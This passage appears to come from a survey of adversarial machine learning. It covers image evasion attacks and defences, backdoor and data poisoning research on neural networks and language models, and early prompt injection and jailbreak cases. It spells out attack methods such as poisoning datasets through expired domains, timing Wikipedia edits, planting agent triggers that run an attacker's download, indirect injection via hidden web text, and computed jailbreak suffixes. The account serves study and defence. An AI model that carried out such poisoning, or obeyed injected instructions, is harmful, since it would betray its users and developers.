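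The last row shows that "targeted" has changed meaning, which still causes confusion. The Berkeley group called an attack targeted if it concerned a particular input. Researchers who work on images usually call an attack targeted if it produces a particular wrong label, such as "yield sign" for a stop sign. This second meaning hardly applies to a spam filter with two classes, because each message has only one possible wrong label.

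Papernot and colleagues also looked at the system around the model. A self-driving car's camera records a scene, software turns the recording into pixels, the model classifies them and the car acts on the result. An attacker may be able to alter the pixels directly, or only the scene in front of the camera. Altering the scene is harder, because the changes have to survive being photographed, but it is possible. Researchers had printed adversarial examples, photographed the printouts and found that a classifier still misclassified them. Others had designed spectacle frames that made a face recogniser misidentify the wearer.

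The survey distinguishes four kinds of training-time attacker: one who can only read the training data, one who can add to it, one who can alter it, and one who can tamper with the learning algorithm. The Berkeley group's attackers can influence learning only through data, so none of them corresponds to the last kind.

Integrity also became a broader category, covering any output that the attacker chooses. The Berkeley group had used the term for harmful inputs that get past the classifier. Papernot and colleagues thought availability was hard to define for a model alone but clear enough for a whole system. For example, an image that makes a self-driving car stop suddenly can block a motorway, even though the model has misread only one picture.

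### When white-box attacks fail

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, since he can ignore what he knows. So if a white-box attack succeeds less often than a black-box one, the white-box attack must be bad.

Papernot and colleagues found this when they tried their substitutes on defended networks. They had adversarially trained a digit classifier with shifts of up to 0.15 per pixel. Attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time when computed directly on the classifier and 39% of the time when computed on a substitute. The same happened with defensive distillation, a method that trains a network to have very small gradients near its training examples. Fast gradient sign attacks failed when computed on the distilled network but worked when computed on an undistilled substitute.

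This flaw is called gradient masking. The defence hides the direction in which the network is sensitive without making it less sensitive, and an attacker can find that direction using another model. Adversarial training with larger shifts, of up to 0.3, avoided this problem. At that attack size, about 1% of attacks succeeded, whether they were computed on the defended network or on another model.

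### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues wrote down what adversarial training should achieve. The learner chooses the network's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the defender looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. As in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the defender anticipates the attacker's best reply, but the attacker now moves last because he sees the finished network.

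Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the limit and takes many small fast gradient sign steps. If a step goes beyond the limit, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. They then trained the network on the resulting images. When they ran PGD from many starting points, it ended at similar losses. They argued from this evidence, which falls short of proof, that other gradient attacks were unlikely to do much better.

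Min-max training can raise accuracy under attack but lower ordinary accuracy, as a linear example shows. Suppose there are the 1,000 weak inputs from the previous section and one strong input that averages +1 or −1, with the same standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift each input by 0.1. The best ordinary classifier uses all 1,001 inputs and is right 97% of the time, but only 20% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 84% of the time, and 82% under attack. Min-max training drops the weak inputs because the attacker can reverse them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, uses a similar example to argue that the loss of ordinary accuracy can be unavoidable.

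The standard test for such defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Madry and colleagues reported that their network still classified 45.8% of the photographs correctly under their strongest PGD attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with stronger attacks, later measured 44.04% for the same network and 0.00% for an undefended one. The defended network's accuracy was modest, but it dropped only slightly under the stronger attacks, unlike that of most other defences from the period.

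### Three rounds of broken defences

Many researchers tried to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training by detecting adversarial examples instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten such detectors and defeated all of them. The detectors' designers had mostly shown that they caught existing attacks, which were designed to fool only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner added the detector to the attack's objective function, so that the attack searched for an image that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would not flag.

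One detector relied on altered digits varying unusually in directions where ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the MNIST images, which is almost always black. The attacks had no constraint against changing border pixels, so they changed them. The detector had learned a peculiarity of the dataset, much as the Berkeley group had warned that intrusion detectors might.

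In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven hid their gradients in some way, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, one of them by Madry and colleagues, were forms of adversarial training.

They had a method for each way of hiding a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack has no direction to follow. The attacker can run the image through the real rounding step but ignore that step when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but usually good enough. If a defence instead resizes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random sizes.

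Athalye and colleagues also warned that a defence is suspect if an attack works better against it with one large step than with many small ones, if black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, or if the attack still fails when the attacker may change the image without limit. An attacker with no limit could replace the image altogether, so any failure must be due to a flaw in the attack.

By 2020, most designers knew that they should test against an adaptive attack, one designed around the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers had tried adaptive attacks, but often weak or incomplete ones, such as attacks on only one part of the defence. Some had made the attack so complicated that it was hard to optimise, and a simpler one worked. The researchers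 chose the thirteen for their teaching value, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the time was broken.

The attacks broke all but two of the 32 defences that the three studies examined. This is partly because designers want attacks on their own defences to fail, and when one does, they can't easily tell whether the defence is good or the attack is bad.

RobustBench was a response to this problem. It tests every network with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. By late 2020, four proposed defences had scored below 2% accuracy in its tests, including two that major conferences had accepted. Its maintainers acknowledge that a fixed test can't adapt to each new defence, but they call adaptive tests "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardise. They instead restrict which kinds of network may enter, to exclude those that merely defeat gradient attacks.

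### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within some limit can change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works even for large networks. It classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

Let the noise on each pixel follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The answer then can't change for any alteration whose Euclidean length is below

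R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. An alteration moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a move of length r lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and this stays above one half as long as r is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The true value of p is unknown, so the defender estimates a lower bound from noisy copies of a single image, typically 100,000 of them. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

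On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store. An attacker could instead change one colour in one pixel by half its brightness range. The guarantee therefore covers very little, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.

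### Image robustness in 2026

Progress on the standard tests has been slow but steady. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, of about 66% in late 2020. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for all 186 adversarially trained entries on the leaderboard. These are the most robust networks for each test, all from 2024:

| Test | Limit per colour value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
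|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of image, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network of the same design first on CIFAR-10. After more than ten years of research, the best network still fails on a quarter of small photographs under an attack whose changes most people would barely notice.

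Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and papers on defences rarely report by how much. The most robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which is right on 99.5% of them. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared defended networks only with undefended ones of the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

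The gains also depend on the chosen limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 47% at the usual limit of 8/255, 22% at twice that limit, and 11% at four times that limit, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Do such attackers exist?

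In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most work on defences studied games between attacker and defender that were unrelated to any real security problem. Few attackers have to start from a particular image and keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone uploading a pirated film can crop the picture or add a coloured border, as long as viewers can still enjoy the film. A defence against tiny changes does not stop these attackers, and if it raises the error rate on ordinary images, it helps an attacker who tries different inputs until one gets through.

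RobustBench's maintainers have replied that the small-change problem is worth studying for other reasons. They cite evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret and transfer better to new tasks. They also point to work on security, including attacks on ad blockers that recognise advertisements by sight, where the advertiser has a reason to keep the advertisement looking the same. Another common reply is that the problem is a minimal test, and a field that can't secure a classifier against tiny changes has little hope against larger ones. This seems a fair defence of the research, but anyone who makes it accepts that a leaderboard score is little evidence of any particular product's security.

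Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, compared research with what security companies see. In one case study, phishing pages got past a commercial detector with crude tricks, such as a blurred or cropped company logo. They also pointed out that a deployed model is usually one component among many, as SpamAssassin's Bayesian score was, so fooling it may not be enough. But attackers choose the easiest method that works, so the evidence shows that gradients were unnecessary against these systems, not what attackers would do if the crude tricks stopped working.

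Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that small changes to images are a toy problem, but argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that it at least had a precise definition, since anyone can check whether a change is within the limit and whether the label is wrong. No formula defines harmful text, and an attacker on a language model can write anything, so a defence can't cover only small changes. Testing is also harder, because gradient attacks work less well on text, which can't change by small amounts, and people often find better attacks by hand. A language model that withstands an automated attack may therefore have faced only a weak one, and researchers later found this fault in tests of defences against prompt injection.

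## Poisoning and backdoors in neural networks, 2017–2026

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes ruined the filter for all mail, and RONI caught the attack messages because each one lowered the filter's accuracy in a test. From 2017, researchers poisoned neural networks so that they made errors only on inputs the attacker chose. On other inputs, these networks are about as accurate as clean ones, so an accuracy test does not reveal the attack.

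### A trigger and a wrong label

Training a large network took weeks on expensive hardware in 2017, so many people paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a trained network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines what a dishonest supplier could do. Customers can test the network on images they have kept back, and will reject it if its accuracy is too low. The supplier therefore wants a network that passes this test but gives a wrong answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

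To plant a backdoor, the supplier copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy and labels the copies with the wrong class. He then trains the network as usual. It learns the ordinary task from the unaltered images, and learns from the copies that the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture.

In the first test, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, where the original images are always dark. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and every network gave the planted answer on over 99.9% of the digits with the pixel. The attack still worked when copies with the pixel made up only 10% of the training set. Someone who runs the training can easily reach that share, but it is very large for an outsider.

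They then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs and planted a backdoor that turned stop signs into speed limit signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note:

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker that became speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
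| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

BadNets also tested the attack on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor can partly survive when the victim adapts the network to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on American traffic signs, whose backdoor produced random wrong answers, and retrained its last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one adapted from a clean network. When the trigger, a yellow square, was added to the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network adapted from a clean one. The researchers then multiplied the weights leading into units that responded only to the trigger by 20 before retraining. This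 lowered accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

The customer's test misses all this because the trigger is rare or absent in ordinary inputs. If a share τ of those inputs contain the trigger, a backdoor that is wrong on all of that share adds at most τ to the error rate. For the bright pixel, τ is zero, so a larger test set doesn't help.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the training data and later adds the trigger to an input. These are the attacker's two moves in the Berkeley group's causative game.

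### Poison with the right label

The attacker in *BadNets* has to mislabel training examples and alter the input he wants misclassified. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) described an attack that requires neither in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their example is a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email but can't edit that email. The focused attack on SpamBayes had the same aim, and its attack messages were also correctly labeled.

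Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular picture of a fish, the target t, as a dog. He takes a picture of a dog, b, and looks for an altered version p that solves

choose p to minimise ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β·‖p − b‖²

f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes for image x just before its final, linear layer. The first term makes the network represent p much as it represents the fish. The second keeps p looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two. A person who sees p correctly labels it "dog". When the final layer is trained on p, the boundary moves to put p on the dogs' side, and the fish next to it ends up there too.

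Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network whose earlier layers stayed fixed while the final layer learned to separate 900 dogs from 900 fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test pictures in turn, adding one poisoned picture each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on the other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The attack never failed partly because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one.

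The attack is much harder if all the layers are retrained. The poisoned picture exploits a flaw in how the early layers represent images, and retraining corrects the flaw, so the network represents the picture as a dog again and the target's representation stays where it was. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisoned pictures from different originals and blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. About 60% of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog then succeeded. In a test with aeroplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of those the network had been least sure of.

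This attacker doesn't need to see the training data but must know the network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) presented poisons that also work on networks the attacker has never seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended the attack to networks trained from scratch.

Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that a defence such as RONI can't detect their attack, just as it had missed most focused attacks on SpamBayes.

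### Buying a share of the web

Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave poisoned pictures online and wait for a program to collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker does not have to rely on chance to get them collected.

Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put whatever they like at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that control of at least 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000 in LAION-400M, cost no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains expired in the meantime. Even on the day it was released, $1,000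 would have bought domains that hosted 0.1% of its images.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can't change the captions, so he has to replace images whose captions already suit his purpose. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed the classification of a chosen picture in 60% of cases. A similar attack made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset, served only error messages from them and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

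Wikipedia requires a different method, because its editors usually undo malicious changes quickly. But people who train models on it use official snapshots, which Wikipedia made twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker who knows roughly when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict this time to within about half an hour. They used records of how long past reversals took to estimate that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits and acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

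"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (2023) reported no known real attack on a web-scale dataset. The paper describes a search of two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The search found one such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements.

### A near-constant number of documents

In experiments on language models, researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Since developers train larger models on more text, this assumption implies that the attacker must plant more documents to poison a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this implication in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

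They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

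Souly and colleagues tested a simple backdoor, in which a trigger phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They measured how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

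With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and this made no clear difference. The table shows how small a share the 250 documents were, and how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
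|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the attack needed somewhat more when they were packed closely together. The researchers suspect that the number of training steps that include poison also matters.

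The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Here the poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When the researchers planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times as much clean data raises the number needed by only about five, although they warn that other formulas would fit as well.

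They acknowledged that they had not tested whether such backdoors survive the full training that developers give a model before release. They had planted only a narrow set of behaviours, and didn't know whether more complex ones would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the most advanced models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

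### Fractions and counts

Kearns and Li proved that a learner can't reach an error of 5% if 4.76% of its examples are corrupt. The 250 documents made up a share of the training data about 30,000 times smaller than that. The two results are consistent because the limit applies to the average error on ordinary inputs, and the backdoored models behaved normally on those.

The newsletter that Kearns and Li's adversary exploited also suggests why clean data fails to dilute a backdoor. Genuine, correctly labelled copies of the newsletter counteract the planted ones, so if the collection grows tenfold and the genuine copies grow with it, the adversary has to plant ten times as many of his own. But if nobody else ever writes the trigger phrase, every document that contains it comes from the attacker, however large the collection, and he needs only enough of them for the model to learn the pattern.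 On this reasoning, a common phrase would require far more planted documents, because the attacker would have to outweigh everyone else who uses it.

Measuring poison as a percentage of the dataset misleads defenders, because a growing dataset does not make them safer. A larger dataset also gives attackers more places to plant documents.

The number of poisoned examples doesn't fully determine a backdoor's strength either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the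 resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were.

To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a simple linear model:

tendency to answer in German = a · (the task is number lists) + b · (the user is Michael)

In the poisoned data, the task and the name always occur together, so only the sum of their weights, a for the task and b for the name, matters. Regularisation then favours a large a and a small b, so the model behaves normally when someone called Michael asks for a story. The clean list examples contain the same task without the name Michael or any German. Training on them pushes a down to about zero, so b has to account for the whole effect in the poisoned data.

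They found the same effect with handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they added the patch to images of other digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set, the share rose to 60.5%. In the experiment with number lists, the backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was.

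### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in web text could plant a harmful action and whether the action would survive everything a developer does afterwards, two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer. The planted action was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

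In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths can appear in an employee's own requests, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything later. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that the command belonged with such paths. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each test request 32 times and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent succeeded on only 3.2% of requests with the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

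Counting the best of 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. An agent that produced the command in 8% of tries, each independent of the others, would score 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The attack also took about 500,000 documents (0.1% of the text), far more than 250. Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 in a single run with a harder trigger, a rare string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. This suggests that a more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues thought it might. But all the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

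### Removing poison from the data

A filter that removes poisoned documents before training has to catch nearly all of them. If 250 are enough for an attack and the filter removes 90%, the attacker can plant 2,500 to leave 250 in the training data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents are hard to recognise because they contain no fake conversations and, when the file path is the trigger, no strange strings.

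Filter designers look for effects that successful poisons can't avoid. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), poisons have to change what the model learns, and successful ones tend to have similar effects on its weights or internal representations. In practice, this signal can be faint. *SAGE* (2026) compares four filters on image datasets in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled. In one test with 250 poisoned images, the best filter found 126 on average and removed 61 clean images by mistake. Another found 87 but discarded about 40,000 images. The best filter also needs someone to identify a few poisoned examples first.

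Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples had almost no effect until they were combined with the right clean data. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

Another approach is to check where data come from. For lists of web addresses, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. Users can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted this. It stops the attack through expired domains completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. For Wikipedia, Carlini and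 colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors can remove malicious edits. A day's delay would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

Neither remedy works for general web crawls, the main source of text for language models, because they have no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and others that found poisoned text can get into realistic collections of this kind.

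### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Someone who receives a finished model can search it for triggers, for example by running an automated search for a short phrase that pushes the model towards the same suspicious output on many different inputs. They can also screen incoming text for unlikely strings, but genuine text contains many of these, and screening would miss a trigger that is an ordinary file path.

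Audits of finished models work better against strong backdoors than weak ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for identifying which task an attacker has poisoned. In three runs on 108 poisoned models, it identified the right task for 53 to 56 and flagged one of 30 clean models. Among the models with the least poison, it identified the right task for only about a third.

The simplest remedy is to continue training on clean data, with widely varying results. Souly and colleagues found that more clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A few thousand clean examples that rewarded English answers to German questions reduced the switch almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. But defenders can write such examples only if they know or guess what the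 attacker planted.

General training on clean data weakened backdoors less in the studies of agents. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning lowered the success rate of one backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and is rewarded for completing them, the rates were 44% and 55%. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

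Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since no one can guarantee clean data or a clean model. Whatever the trigger, the attack does no harm until the agent executes the command.

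## Prompt injection and adversarial prompts, 2022–2026

Hu and colleagues' agents ran the attacker's command because they had been trained on poisoned data. An attacker can sometimes get the same result from a model trained on clean data by putting an instruction in something the model will read.

### One stream of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. From the tokens x₁ to xₙ that it has received or written so far, it computes

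p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

which gives the probability of each possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Whatever the model needs to know must be in this sequence, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text. When the model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a mailbox, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence.

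Suppose Anna asks her email assistant to send Bob tomorrow's agenda, at the new address in his latest email. Bob's email also contains a newsletter that he has forwarded. The model receives:

| Author | Text |
|---|---|
| The developer | Help the user with her email |
| Anna | Send Bob the agenda, at the address in his latest email |
| Bob | His new address |
| The newsletter's author | A line asking AI assistants to put the word "pineapple" in the next message they write |

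Anna wants the assistant to use Bob's address and ignore the newsletter. Developers put markers between the parts of the input, but the markers are also tokens, and the model computes its next token from all the tokens together. Because the model has learned to follow instructions, it may follow the one in the newsletter and send Bob an agenda containing the word "pineapple". The word is harmless, but a request to forward Anna's mail to a stranger would reach the model in the same way.

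### From a translation trick to hidden web text

In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told the model to ignore its directions and output a joke phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when he warned it that the text might contain tricks.

The software developer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and carelessly written software runs it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the flaw privately on 3 May.

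Within days, people used the attack against a real system. On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Strangers got it to repeat nonsense, disclose its instructions and announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The hijacking, which is listed in the AI Incident Database, embarrassed the company but did little other damage because the bot could only post replies.

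Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks worked. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and tried to make the model print a phrase of their choice. Their best attack made the newest version of GPT-3 print the phrase 58.6% of the time, and attempts to extract the developer's instructions succeeded up to 23.6% of the time. The smallest version printed the phrase in only 13.8% of attempts, probably because it was worse at following instructions, including the attacker's.

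These attackers typed into the application themselves. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead leave text where somebody else's model would read it, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. The researchers made pages on their own computers with instructions that a human reader would not see. One page instructed the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. When a researcher playing the user asked about the weather, Bing Chat replied with questions about his plans, his job and whether he wrote under a pen name, none of which the hidden text had suggested. Microsoft's software ended a conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it let similar text through when it came from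 a web page.

Greshake and colleagues also built an assistant much like Anna's, with tools for reading mail, sending mail and looking up contacts. An email containing instructions in English made the assistant send those instructions to people in the address book, whose own assistants might then do the same, so the email could spread as a computer worm. These were qualitative demonstrations on early systems, so they show that the attacks were possible but give little evidence of how reliable they were.

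### Jailbreaks and computed suffixes

A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although both can use the same tricks of wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the developer's intentions, and a prompt injection as somebody else working against the user's. Usage varies, and the takeover of remoteli.io is called a prompt injection even though the strangers responsible were its users. The distinction matters for defence because a jailbreak asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon, while a prompt injection can ask for something acceptable. Anna's assistant is meant to send emails, and the injected request to send one is wrong only because of who made it, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't protect her.

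People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, inventing a role or a story that got the model to comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program to generate them in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The program adds a string of tokens, called the suffix, to the end of an unchanged harmful request and adjusts the suffix to make a compliant answer more likely. A token can't change by a small amount, as a pixel can, so the program uses the gradient only to suggest promising replacements, then tests them and keeps the best.

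This attack applies the 2013 evasion attack to text, using gradients to optimize an objective against a finished model. Against Vicuna, an open model, Zou and colleagues got harmful answers to 99 of 100 test requests. Suffixes computed on open models also worked on other models, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable than PaLM-2 and Claude because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

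However, the method is much less efficient on text than on images. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's spammer, using a full dictionary, needed about as many queries to get one message past a naive Bayes filter.

### Teaching the model what to ignore

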